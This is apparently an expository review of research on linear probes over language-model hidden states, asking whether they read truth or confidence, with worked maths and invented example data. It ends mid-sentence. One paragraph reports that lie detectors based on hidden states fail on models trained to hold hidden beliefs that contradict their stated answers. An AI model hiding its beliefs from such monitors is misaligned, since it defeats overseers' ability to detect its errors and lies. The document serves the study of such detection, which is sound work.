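# Separability of truth and confidence signals in language model hidden states across domains

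## Hidden states, linear probes and the question of what a probe reads

A large language model is a neural network that uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next piece, producing many intermediate numbers along the way. Since 2022, several groups have trained small classifiers, called truth probes, on those numbers and found that they can often tell true statements from false ones, or correct answers from wrong ones. Once trained, a truth probe needs no answer key, which makes it attractive for catching a model's errors or lies as they happen. It is less clear what the probe detects, because models tend to be more confident when they are right, so a classifier that tracked only confidence would also score well. Researchers have therefore begun to compare the two signals, and their results vary with the subject of the questions and with the model.

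### Hidden states, layers and token positions

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which updates it using information from earlier tokens. A hidden state is the vector for one token after one layer. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) uses two models, OPT-6.7b and LLaMA2-7b, each with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in every hidden state. A twenty-token answer from either model has 640 hidden states, or about 2.6 million numbers, so a researcher has to choose which of them to examine.

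Probes usually work best on layers in the middle of the stack or somewhat above it. Azaria and Mitchell expected the lowest layers to carry low-level features of the text and the last layer to be used mainly for choosing the next token. Their classifier for true and false sentences did best at layer 20 of OPT-6.7b and layer 16 of LLaMA2-7b. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, also found the strongest signal in middle to later layers.

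In models of this kind, a hidden state can reflect only its own token and the tokens before it. At the last token of the question the model has not yet written anything, so a probe there must give the same score to a correct and a wrong answer to that question. The final token of the answer is the first whose hidden state can reflect the whole answer. Orgad and colleagues also probed the "exact answer tokens", those whose change would alter whether the answer is right, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On mathematics questions, their probes of Mistral-7b-Instruct scored 0.72 at the end of the question, 0.74 at the last token the model wrote and 0.92 at the last exact answer token, on a scale (the AUC, explained below) where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They take the signal at the end of the question, before any answer exists, to reflect the model's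 general ability to answer the question, which is nearer to confidence than to the truth of any particular answer.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, located the signal by intervening on hidden states. They asked LLaMA-2-13B to label the false statement that Chicago is in Canada as TRUE or FALSE, then overwrote single hidden states with those from a run in which the city was Toronto. The swap pushed the model towards TRUE when made at the city's name, at the end of the statement (including its full stop), or at the end of the prompt, just before the label. The words at the end of the statement are the same in both runs. Marks and Tegmark hypothesise that the model stores the truth value of the whole statement there, and they placed their probes at that point.

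A probe at the usual position may well have access to a confidence signal as well as a truth signal. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026), a study of 12 models, traces what probes pick up to two routes, one that carries information from the question and one that starts in the generated answer. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) summarises recent work which found that, while still answering, models compute the confidence they will later state and store it at positions next to the answer.

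### Three ways to fit a linear probe

A linear probe turns a hidden state $h$ into a score by a weighted sum of its entries,

$$s(h) = w \cdot h + b,$$

where $w$ has one weight for each entry and $b$ is a constant. Geometrically, $w$ is a direction, and the score measures how far $h$ lies along it. Researchers favour linear probes partly because a more flexible classifier can learn too much by itself. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, describes a check in which the probe has to learn random labels, something that only memorising makes possible. Non-linear probes tend to lose much of their apparent advantage under that check.

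The simplest way to obtain $w$ is to subtract the mean hidden state of the wrong answers from that of the correct ones: $w = \mu^+ - \mu^-$. This difference of class means requires no optimisation.

Logistic regression searches for the weights that predict the labels best. It converts the score into a probability, $p = 1/(1+e^{-s(h)})$, and adjusts $w$ and $b$ to minimise

$$-\sum_i \left[\, y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i) \,\right],$$

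where $y_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A confident miss costs a great deal under this formula, a hesitant one much less.

Ridge regression suits a numerical target rather than a yes-or-no one. It minimises $\sum_i (y_i - s(h_i))^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$. The second term keeps the weights small, and the researcher sets its strength, $\lambda$. Without it, a probe with 4,096 weights could fit a few thousand examples perfectly by chance. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) used ridge regression to predict how often a model answers a question correctly over repeated attempts. The probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with the actual shares of correct answers, grouped into bins, although the prompt asked only for an answer and did not mention confidence.

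Difference of means and logistic regression can return different directions from the same data. Suppose that truth shifts a two-number hidden state along (1, 0), while an unrelated feature, such as sentence length, scatters it widely along (1, 1). The difference of means will be close to (1, 0). Logistic regression will move towards (1, −1), because the unrelated feature cancels out along that direction. This improves its predictions but takes it further from the truth direction. Marks and Tegmark found that the choice of method also affects how well a probe's direction can change a model's output. They added each probe's direction to the hidden states of false statements and measured how far the model moved towards labelling them TRUE, with 0 for no effect and 1 for the full distance. For LLaMA-2-13B probes fitted on statements about cities, the difference of means scored 0.77 and logistic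 regression 0.13, although the two classified the test statements about equally well.

### Scoring a probe

Accuracy is the share of cases that a probe puts on the right side of a threshold. Many studies report the AUC instead, short for "area under the curve": the chance that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. With two correct and two wrong answers the calculation takes three lines:

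- Scores of the correct answers: 0.9 and 0.6. Scores of the wrong answers: 0.7 and 0.2.
- Of the four pairs, the correct answer wins three (0.9 against 0.7, 0.9 against 0.2, 0.6 against 0.2) and loses one (0.6 against 0.7).
- AUC = 3/4 = 0.75.

An AUC below 0.5 means that the ranking is reversed, as it would be for a probe that tracked the opposite of the intended property. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores and needs no threshold, so it can differ considerably from accuracy. On 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had generated, Azaria and Mitchell's last-layer classifier had an AUC of 0.76 but an accuracy of only 62% at the standard threshold of 0.5, because it labelled too many sentences true. Raising the threshold to about 0.87, a value they chose on part of the data, increased accuracy on the rest to 71%.

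Calibration error is the average gap between the probability a model or probe assigns to its answers and the share of those answers that are correct. For example, a well-calibrated model is correct on 70% of the answers it gives a 70% probability.

### How truth probes arose

Linear probes were in use before researchers applied them to truth. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced them as a tool for examining a network layer by layer, and language researchers used similar classifiers to test whether hidden states encode grammatical properties such as parts of speech. Belinkov warns in a review that a successful probe shows that a property correlates with the hidden state, but does not show whether the model uses that property. The same limit applies to later probing work.

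Truth became a target at the end of 2022. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, which appeared as a preprint that December and at the ICLR conference in 2023, looked for a truth direction without any labels. They completed each yes-or-no question once with "Yes" and once with "No". From each of the two sets of hidden states they subtracted its own average, so that the words "Yes" and "No" could not serve as a cue. Then they fitted a probe that gives the two completions probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ of being true, by minimising

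$$\left(p^+ - (1-p^-)\right)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term of the loss pushes the probabilities of an answer and its negation to sum to 1, and the second rules out the trivial solution in which both are 0.5. Over five models and ten datasets, the probe averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. A misleading prompt full of wrongly answered questions lowered the accuracy of one model's answers (UnifiedQA) from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe stayed above 82%. These results are good evidence that the probe does more than copy the output, but weaker evidence that it detects truth, because a confident mistake satisfies the loss just as well, for example with a probability of 0.95 for the false answer and 0.05 for its negation.

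Azaria and Mitchell (preprint, 26 April 2023) used labels but set a harder test, training on five topics and testing on a sixth. Their dataset had 6,084 true and false sentences on topics such as cities, animals and chemical elements. Their classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, so it was not a linear probe. Its accuracy averaged 71% on OPT-6.7b and 83% on LLaMA2-7b. Asking OPT-6.7b directly whether a sentence was true, with a few labelled examples in the prompt, gave about 54%. Sentence probability was also an unreliable guide to truth. OPT-6.7b assigned a much higher probability to "The Earth is flat" than to "The world is round and rotates", whereas the classifier gave them truth scores of 0.03 and 0.62.

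By October 2023, when Marks and Tegmark published, critics had noticed that Azaria and Mitchell's classifier failed on sentences containing "not". The classifier might have been tracking something correlated with truth, such as the probability of the text. Negation can make probable text false. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the most probable country is France. Across Marks and Tegmark's negated statements about cities, truth and the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned correlated at −0.63. Probes they trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets of this kind, but truth probes trained on comparisons of numbers in the two larger models classified statements about Spanish vocabulary with more than 95% accuracy.

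So text probability cannot be the whole explanation, but confidence still can be, or at least a large part of it. Marks and Tegmark deliberately chose statements that their models were very likely to understand, and for such statements, the ones a model treats as true are nearly the same as the ones that are true. They concede that they cannot separate truth from closely related properties such as "commonly believed".

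In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) examined cases in which a probe and the model's own output disagree. In their opening example, the model is asked whether the singer Sting is a police officer. It gives "yes" a probability of 0.70, but the probe classifies that answer as wrong. They fitted logistic-regression probes to GPT2-XL and GPT-J on three sets of questions. For GPT-J, the probe's accuracy advantage over the output ranged from less than one percentage point on general yes-or-no questions to more than twenty on CREAK, a set of true and false claims.

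Outside CREAK, the probe was rarely confidently right when the output was confidently wrong. In most disagreements one of the two was uncertain, and Liu and colleagues attributed much of the probes' advantage to better calibration. The comparison was also uneven, because the probes had seen many labelled examples and the models had seen none. After Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question-and-answer pairs, its output beat the probe on two of the three datasets. A probe that wins mainly through better calibration looks more like a better measure of confidence than evidence that the model knows the truth and lies.

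Later work still leaves doubt about what a probe reads. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four lie detectors, two of them probes on hidden states. When prompts induced models to lie, all four detectors did better on more capable models. On 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradict what they say, every detector that used hidden states or output probabilities performed much worse. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

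### Why test accuracy cannot settle the matter

*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) describes an experiment on cases where a model misjudges its own answer. In one example, a model answers 197 to the question "What is 14 × 14?", when the right answer is 196. When asked whether it believes its answer is correct, the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.86. A probe that reads truth should give the hidden state at "197" a low score, while a probe that reads confidence should give it a high one. Confidence here means the model's self-judgement, its yes-or-no verdict on its own answer. Other measures of confidence may not agree with this one.

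Most answers offer no such contrast. Take an invented sample of 1,000 answers from a model whose self-judgement is usually right:

| | Model endorses its answer | Model rejects its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer correct | 600 | 40 |
| Answer wrong | 60 | 300 |

A probe that read only self-judgement would classify 900 of these answers correctly, giving an accuracy of 90% and an AUC of 0.89, with ties counted as half. Real probes often do no better. The best ones that Orgad and colleagues report on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, reached AUCs of 0.85 and 0.83 on two models. A probe could reach scores of that size by reading either truth or self-judgement. A larger test set from the same source would not show which, because it would contain the four kinds of answer in the same proportions.

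Training a probe on correctness labels also does not guarantee that it reads correctness. Suppose that being correct shifts a hidden state by a vector $t$, and that endorsement by the model shifts it by a vector $c$. In the sample above, the model endorses 94% of its correct answers and 17% of its wrong ones, so the difference of class means is $t + 0.77c$. This direction includes most of the confidence shift even though the labels record only correctness. If $t$ and $c$ are at right angles and $c$ is more than about 1.14 times as long as $t$, this "truth probe" will rank the endorsed answer 197 above a correct answer that the model rejects. Accuracy on the whole sample would not reveal this error, which appears only in the conflict cases. These are the 40 answers that are correct but rejected and the 60 that are wrong but endorsed.

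## What is meant by truth and by confidence

To find the conflict cases in a set of answers, a researcher needs one label for truth and another for confidence. Each label can be defined in several ways, and the choice determines which answers count as conflict cases. For example, a model can state 95% confidence in an answer and then decline to bet on it, so whether it counts as confident depends on whether the researcher uses its stated confidence or its betting behavior.

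### Statements, answers and questions

In the narrow sense, truth is a property of statements. The researcher writes a sentence such as "Chicago is in Canada", labels it true or false after checking the facts, and shows it to the model. The label does not depend on what a model would have said, so it is the same for every model.

Correctness is a property of an answer that the model wrote, and a person or a program judges it by comparing the answer with a key. Unlike false sentences that a researcher made up, wrong answers are ones to which the model assigned enough probability to write them, and they usually come with some confidence.

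Grading also introduces errors. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared automatic grades with human ones on 200 outputs and found five disagreements. All five were correct mathematics answers that the program had marked wrong because of their formatting. Such errors matter more for conflict cases than for overall accuracy. If a grader marked wrong 5% of the 600 correct and endorsed answers in the invented sample above, 30 correct answers would be added to the 60 that are wrong but endorsed, so a third of that group would be correct. Since the errors affect mathematics and not factual recall, they could also be mistaken for a difference between domains.

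A question's expected accuracy is the share of correct answers a model would give if it answered the question very many times, with some randomness in its choice of words. A right and a wrong answer to the same question therefore have the same expected accuracy.

### Statements that are neither true nor false for a model

An answer key may contain facts that a model never learned. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that a probe trained on such labels can end up reflecting the researcher's knowledge instead of the model's. They define truth relative to the model. If $K$ is the knowledge a model retains from training and $\zeta$ is a threshold above 0.5, a statement $\phi$ is

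- true for the model if $P(\phi \mid K) \geq \zeta$,
- false for the model if $P(\neg\phi \mid K) \geq \zeta$,
- neither if both probabilities are below $\zeta$.

"True" here means "strongly supported by what the model retained", so a popular misconception could count as true. This definition is closer to confidence than to truth in the ordinary sense.

A probe with only two classes, true and false, cannot label text as neither. If it gives a text a probability of 0.5, the model may lack the relevant knowledge, the probe may need more training, or the text may have no truth value, as with a request to pass the salt or the unfinished sentence "Boston is in".

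Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested a probe that classifies statements as true, false or neither, using 16 open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They took true and false statements about cities, medicines and word meanings from databases. For the "neither" class, they generated names that imitate the letter patterns of real ones, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Their method trains one linear probe for each class against the other two, learns which tokens are most informative, and combines the three scores into probabilities. It scored above 0.7 in all but one combination of model and topic, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They also tested a difference-of-means probe with an added rule that labels unusual cases "neither". On word meanings in one Qwen2.5 model, that probe correctly labelled only 7% of the statements with invented words, while the three-class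 probe correctly labelled almost all of them.

This is good evidence that "false" and "unknown" are different states in these models, at least for invented names. It is weaker evidence about real gaps in knowledge. The probes for "neither" often did well in early layers, which Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad suggest may reflect sensitivity to rare or unfamiliar combinations of tokens. A model could detect that "Staakess" is an odd word without having any signal for a real but obscure town it has no information about. The true and false labels still came from databases, so when a model has a fact wrong, the label in the training data contradicts the model's version of that fact.

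### Measures of confidence

The usual measures of confidence can all be obtained without knowing the correct answers. They differ in what a researcher must have the model do and in how early the result is available.

| Measure | How to obtain it | When it is available |
|---|---|---|
| Self-judgement | Ask whether the answer is correct and take the verdict, or the probability of "Yes" | After the answer |
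| Stated confidence | Ask for a number or a phrase such as "fairly confident" | After the answer, or before it if the model has to predict its success |
| Token probability | Multiply the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens it wrote | Once the answer is complete |
| Token entropy | Measure how widely the probabilities for the next token are spread | Before the first word of the answer, and at every later token |
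| Agreement across samples | Ask the same question repeatedly and compare the answers | After several complete answers |
| Willingness to act | Offer a choice, such as answering or passing, with a payoff for each outcome | Before or after the answer |

Entropy is $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability of option $i$. It is zero when one option has all the probability and largest when every option is equally likely. Token probability and token entropy mix uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the wording. A model that is certain of "Hartford" may still split its probability between opening with "Hartford" and "The capital is". Semantic entropy avoids this by sampling several answers, grouping those with the same meaning and applying the formula to the groups.

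*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) explains a model's intrinsic uncertainty in terms of agreement across samples. A model is confident in an answer if it would probably give the same answer when asked again. This definition does not depend on whether the answer is true, so a model that consistently repeats a mistake counts as confident in it.

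Willingness to act depends on the payoffs as well as on confidence. Ghosh and colleagues gave 1 point for a correct answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. If $p$ is the chance of being right, answering earns $p - 2(1-p)$ points on average, which is positive when $p$ exceeds two thirds. A model may therefore pass even when its confidence in its answer is above one half.

### Why expected accuracy is close to confidence

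Suppose that a model answers one question 50 times and is correct in 30 of the samples. The estimate of its expected accuracy is 0.6, with a standard error of about 0.07. Now suppose that the model has to commit itself to a single confidence, $c$, before it answers. The average squared error of that confidence over the 50 samples is

$$0.6\,(1-c)^2 + 0.4\,c^2,$$

which is smallest at $c = 0.6$, where it equals 0.24. A confidence of 0.9 would give an error of 0.33. So the best confidence available before answering is the expected accuracy itself.

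Confidence here has to be calibrated on each question, not just on average. Yona and colleagues point out that a model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. If a model answers one question correctly in all 50 samples and another in 10 of 50, a flat confidence of 0.6 is calibrated over the 100 answers but wrong for both questions. Confidences of 1.0 and 0.2 would match the expected accuracy on each.

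A probe that output those two values would look like a good detector of correct answers, even though it would give correct and wrong answers to the harder question the same score of 0.2. There are 60 correct answers and 40 wrong ones, and all the wrong ones are to the harder question. Of the 2,400 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, the probe would rank 2,000 correctly and tie on 400, for an AUC of 0.92.

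A probe trained to predict expected accuracy is not clearly a truth probe. The ridge-regression probe in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap* was trained on a target of this kind. Its training did not require it to separate right and wrong answers to the same question, so it could succeed by estimating how likely the model was to answer each question correctly, as a well-calibrated forecaster would.

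Expected accuracy depends on an answer key, so it is not simply a measure of the model's actual confidence. If a model gives the same wrong answer 50 times, its agreement is perfect but its expected accuracy is zero. A probe that gave such questions low scores would have learned something that agreement does not measure, perhaps which topics the model tends to get wrong.

Entropy can also vary while expected accuracy stays the same, as in the question with 30 correct samples. If the other 20 samples all give the same wrong answer, the entropy over distinct answers is 0.97 bits. If they give 20 different wrong answers, it is 2.70 bits. Expected accuracy is 0.6 in both cases. If the answer key instead marked the answer given 20 times as correct, expected accuracy would fall to 0.4 without any change in the model's behaviour.

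### How far the measures agree

Ghosh and colleagues compared several measures of confidence on the same questions, with hypotheses and pass marks fixed in advance. They used five of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Each model answered 500 questions from each of six sets: popular facts and obscure facts from PopQA, short but difficult questions from SimpleQA, school arithmetic problems from GSM8K, and easier and harder problems from MATH.

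Ghosh and colleagues asked for confidence in three formats: a whole number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and the answer-or-pass choice. If the formats all measured the same underlying confidence, they should rank the answers in a similar order. Ghosh and colleagues required a rank correlation of at least 0.60, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They found correlations of 0.13 between numbers and labels, 0.25 between labels and passing, and −0.07 between numbers and passing.

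Part of the problem is that the model's stated confidence hardly varies. Of 15,000 numerical replies, 13,121 were 90 or higher. In 26.8% of those cases, the model passed when it had the choice, even though a true 90% chance of being right would make answering worth 0.7 points on average. Other experiments find that stated confidence predicts whether a model commits to an answer, so this mismatch may not hold for every model or prompt.

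Stated confidence was also nearly unrelated to a linear probe that read the last token of the question, with a pooled rank correlation of 0.086. The probe agreed moderately with sampling in most combinations of model and question set. This is partly to be expected, because the probe was trained to predict whether ten sampled answers would vary more than the median for that combination. After Ghosh and colleagues calibrated the signals within each combination, the pooled correlation between stated confidence and the probe rose to 0.83. They attribute most of the rise to differences in difficulty between the combinations, so the higher correlation is weak evidence of agreement on individual answers.

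All three signals were available for 842 questions, and each could be compared with whether the answer was correct. Stated confidence came from the five labels. The models answered 28% of these questions correctly.

| Signal | Calibration error (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) | Squared error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe on the question | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
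| Agreement among ten samples | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Resolution measures how far accuracy at each level of confidence departs from the overall average. A forecaster who gave every answer a confidence of 0.28, the overall accuracy, would have no calibration error, no resolution and a squared error of about 0.20. Of the three signals, stated confidence is closest to this forecaster, because it has the best calibration but separates correct answers from wrong ones least well. The exact values may not carry over to larger models, since all five models are small members of one family and the 842 questions come from only ten of the thirty combinations.

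In a follow-up at 21 depths, the probes also first reached an AUC of 0.65 earlier for factual questions than for reasoning questions, on average about 7% of the way through the layers compared with 28%. But in 9 of the 11 factual combinations, the probe at that depth did no better than a classifier that saw only the words of the question, so this result is weak evidence that a model registers early whether it can recall a fact. The gap between factual and reasoning questions is also less certain than the averages suggest, because Ghosh and colleagues designed the follow-up after seeing the results of a coarser test, and leaving out GSM8K reduces the gap from 21 to 13 percentage points.

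### What "metacognitive" claims

Many papers call signals of this kind metacognitive. In psychology, metacognition covers both monitoring one's own thinking, such as judging whether an answer is right, and controlling it, such as deciding to spend more effort. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) found no agreed definition in their survey of language model research, *Metacognition in LLMs*. Li and colleagues use the word for a model's ability to evaluate its competence from its internal representations, whereas Fleig-Goldstein looks for a model that changes its strategy when the task changes.

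Claims about a model's metacognition are often purely statistical. "Metacognitive sensitivity" is how well confidence separates correct from wrong answers, and "metacognitive calibration" is how closely it matches the rate of success. Some researchers also divide the sensitivity of confidence by the sensitivity of the answers themselves, so that a model does not score high just because the task is easy. A ratio of 1 means that confidence reflects all the information behind the answers. The survey by Liu and colleagues reports ratios of about 0.85 to 1.05 from work that used token probabilities and about 0.62 to 0.92 from work that used self-reported confidence. The comparison is loose because the models differed, but the assessment of a model's metacognition evidently depends on how confidence is measured.

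None of these statistics shows that a model inspects its own states. Neither does a successful confidence probe, because the researcher reads the hidden state, not the model. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The model's report must depend on internal states in a way that the input alone could not reproduce, which they call privileged access. The report must also come from a second-order representation, which represents another of the model's states.

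A later study re-examined experiments by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues that seemed to show introspection. The experiments asked models to predict labels describing how strongly remembered facts and contradicting evidence competed inside the model. Llama 3-70B predicted 46% of the labels for remembered facts correctly. A linear probe given only the initial vectors for two names, before any layer had processed them, predicted 50% correctly. The model could therefore have done the task without access to its later states.

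In an experiment where privileged access was not in doubt, Lindsey altered Claude models' hidden states directly and found that the models sometimes reported the change. Singh and colleagues repeated the test on open models and added trials in which the prompt merely told the model to be obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B often reported tampering in those trials too, and it performed near chance when asked whether the prompt or its hidden states had been changed. Its reports may reflect a general sensitivity to anything unusual.

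The best-controlled positive result that Singh and colleagues discuss comes from Plunkett and colleagues, who trained GPT-4o to make choices according to randomly generated preferences. The model's later descriptions of those preferences had a correlation of 0.54 with the ones that drove its choices, although their numerical values never appeared in its training data. This result is hard to explain by guessing from the input, but the model could be using stored knowledge about itself instead of observing a decision in progress. Singh and colleagues conclude that the evidence for introspection is insufficient, but they don't claim that models lack the ability. They also concede that they have no direct test for second-order representations.

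Much of this dispute depends on how demanding the definition is. Some philosophers hold that people answer "Do I believe this?" by considering whether it is true. A model could judge its own answer in the same way, by working out 14 × 14 again when asked whether 197 is correct. Self-judgement would then be a second attempt at the question, and the model would endorse a wrong answer when it missed the mistake the second time. A probe could find a self-judgement direction distinct from the correctness direction even in a model with no dedicated sense of its own confidence.

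## What it means for two signals to be separable, and how to test it

Researchers use "separable" for at least five relations between truth and confidence. The table lists them from the weakest claim to the strongest, using self-judgement as the measure of confidence. The same definitions work for other measures once a researcher divides the answers into high and low confidence.

| Sense | Claim | Test |
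|---|---|---|
| Decodability | A linear probe can predict each label better than chance | AUC of each probe on new answers |
| Small cosine | The two probes' directions are nearly at right angles | Cosine between the weight vectors |
| Conditional prediction | Each score predicts its own label when the other label is held fixed | AUC for correctness among endorsed answers only and among rejected answers only, and the same for self-judgement |
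| Conflict ordering | The correctness score ranks correct but rejected answers above wrong but endorsed ones, and the self-judgement score does the reverse | AUC on the conflict cases alone |
| Independent control | Changing one signal inside the model leaves the other as it was | Intervention on the hidden states |

Catching a model's confident mistakes requires conflict ordering. Decodability, a small cosine and conditional prediction are easier to demonstrate, but none of them guarantees conflict ordering.

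### One score can predict both labels

Suppose that a model gives 500 correct answers, of which it endorses 450, and 500 wrong answers, of which it endorses 150. A score of 1 for every endorsed answer and 0 for every rejected one reads self-judgement and nothing else. There are 250,000 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer:

- In 450 × 350 = 157,500 pairs, the correct answer scores higher.
- In 450 × 150 + 50 × 350 = 85,000 pairs, the scores are tied.
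- In 50 × 150 = 7,500 pairs, the wrong answer scores higher.

With ties counted as half, the AUC for correctness is (157,500 + 42,500)/250,000 = 0.80. The AUC for self-judgement is 1, so this one score decodes both labels.

The 7,500 pairs that it gets wrong are exactly those that match a correct but rejected answer with a wrong but endorsed one, so its AUC on the conflict cases is 0. These pairs are only 3% of the total, and a score that ranked all of them correctly, with everything else unchanged, would have an overall AUC of 0.83. That difference is small enough to be hidden by ordinary variation between datasets and layers.

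### Why a small cosine is weak evidence

Many studies compare two probes by the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors,

$$\cos(w_1, w_2) = \frac{w_1 \cdot w_2}{\lVert w_1 \rVert \, \lVert w_2 \rVert},$$

which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A value near 0 looks like evidence that the model keeps two signals apart. In a space with thousands of dimensions, though, almost any two vectors are nearly at right angles.

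The cosine between two random vectors of length 1 in $n$ dimensions is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$. If we rotate the space so that one vector lies along the first axis, the cosine is the first entry of the other vector. The squares of that vector's $n$ entries add up to 1 and all have the same distribution, so each is $1/n$ on average. The hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B have 3,584 entries, so the typical size of the cosine is about 0.017, and roughly 95% of random pairs have a cosine between −0.033 and 0.033. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* reports a cosine below 0.04 between ridge probes for accuracy and stated confidence, which is close to that range. In the same study, however, differences of means gave cosines as far apart as +0.26 and −0.63, depending on the prompt.

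A small cosine between two probes is consistent with separate signals, but equally consistent with two noisy probes for the same signal. Suppose each probe is the sum of a shared direction of length 1 and its own noise direction of length 5, with all three directions at right angles. The cosine between the probes is then 1/26, or about 0.04. But if the hidden states hardly vary along the noise directions, the two probes score each answer almost identically.

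Real hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) estimated that its data from Llama-3.3-70B had fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192. A probe's weights in the remaining dimensions barely affect its scores, but they count fully towards the cosine.

Two scores can move together even when the cosine between their directions is exactly 0. For example, if the two entries of a two-number hidden state correlate at 0.9, the scores along the perpendicular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) also correlate at 0.9. If both entries track self-judgement, a "correctness probe" along (1, 0) will misrank every conflict case, like the score in the example above. Ying and Ravfogel's team found something similar with truth. They trained a truth probe on several kinds of statement, removed its direction from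 the hidden states, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated the process. The first five directions were at right angles to one another, and each classified statements from every domain with high accuracy.

A better comparison takes the data into account:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_1, w_2) = \frac{w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_2}{\sqrt{w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_1}\,\sqrt{w_2^\top \Sigma\, w_2}}.$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how the entries of the hidden states vary together, and the weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, tested how well this cosine predicts transfer, using 24 datasets on truthfulness, gender and general language tasks. They compared each probe with one trained on the target dataset. The weighted cosine explained more than 93% of the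 variation in the transferred probes' AUC in every condition, while the ordinary cosine explained as little as 6%. The weighted cosine tracked AUC less closely when the comparison probe was a difference of means.

Showing that two signals are separable is a different task from predicting transfer, and it should not require a low weighted cosine. Correctness and endorsement correlate at 0.61 in the sample of 1,000 answers, so two perfect probes, one for each label, would have a weighted cosine of 0.61 even though their outputs would differ on every conflict case.

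Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if every combination of their values makes sense, as with gender and language, and they define an adjusted inner product under which such concepts are at right angles. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) treats values of this product near zero as a sign of approximate separability. But Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, report that later work weakened the evidence for this reading, because random vectors can also be nearly at right angles after the adjustment. Park and colleagues' theory also relies on pairs of words such as "king" and "queen", and *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that truthfulness has no such pairs.

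### An additive model of the hidden state

Lu sets out a simple model that makes the conflict test precise. Let $o$ be +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and let $s$ be +1 if the model endorses the answer and −1 if it rejects it. The hidden state is

$$h = \alpha\, o\, v_t + \beta\, s\, v_c + \eta\, o s\, v_x + \varepsilon.$$

The vectors $v_t$, $v_c$ and $v_x$ represent correctness, self-judgement and their interaction. If each has length 1, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\eta$ are the strengths of the three parts. The interaction is any difference in the effect of correctness between endorsed and rejected answers. The noise $\varepsilon$ has a mean of zero.

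Write $\mu_{+-}$ for the mean hidden state of answers that are correct but rejected, with the sign for correctness first, and likewise for the others:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mu_{++} &= \alpha v_t + \beta v_c + \eta v_x, & \mu_{+-} &= \alpha v_t - \beta v_c - \eta v_x,\\
\mu_{-+} &= -\alpha v_t + \beta v_c - \eta v_x, & \mu_{--} &= -\alpha v_t - \beta v_c + \eta v_x.
\end{aligned}$$

To isolate correctness, subtract wrong from correct among the endorsed answers, do the same among the rejected ones, and take the average. For self-judgement, subtract rejected from endorsed among the correct answers and among the wrong ones:

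$$\begin{aligned}
W_t &= \tfrac12\left[(\mu_{++}-\mu_{-+}) + (\mu_{+-}-\mu_{--})\right] = 2\alpha v_t,\\
W_c &= \tfrac12\left[(\mu_{++}-\mu_{+-}) + (\mu_{-+}-\mu_{--})\right] = 2\beta v_c.
\end{aligned}$$

The interaction cancels in both of these main-effect contrasts, but $W_t$ would be above zero even if hidden states differed by correctness only among endorsed answers. The average also gives all four kinds of answer equal weight, however rare they are. Among Qwen2.5-7B's mathematics answers in Lu's data, 1,719 are wrong but endorsed and only 168 are correct but rejected, so the mean of the smaller group is much less certain.

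The sum of the two contrasts is

$$W_t + W_c = 2\alpha v_t + 2\beta v_c = \mu_{++} - \mu_{--},$$

the difference between correct answers that the model endorses and wrong answers that it rejects. This is the usual correct-minus-incorrect contrast in its purest form, when self-judgement is always right. In general, if the model endorses a share $p$ of its correct answers and $q$ of its wrong ones, the difference of class means is

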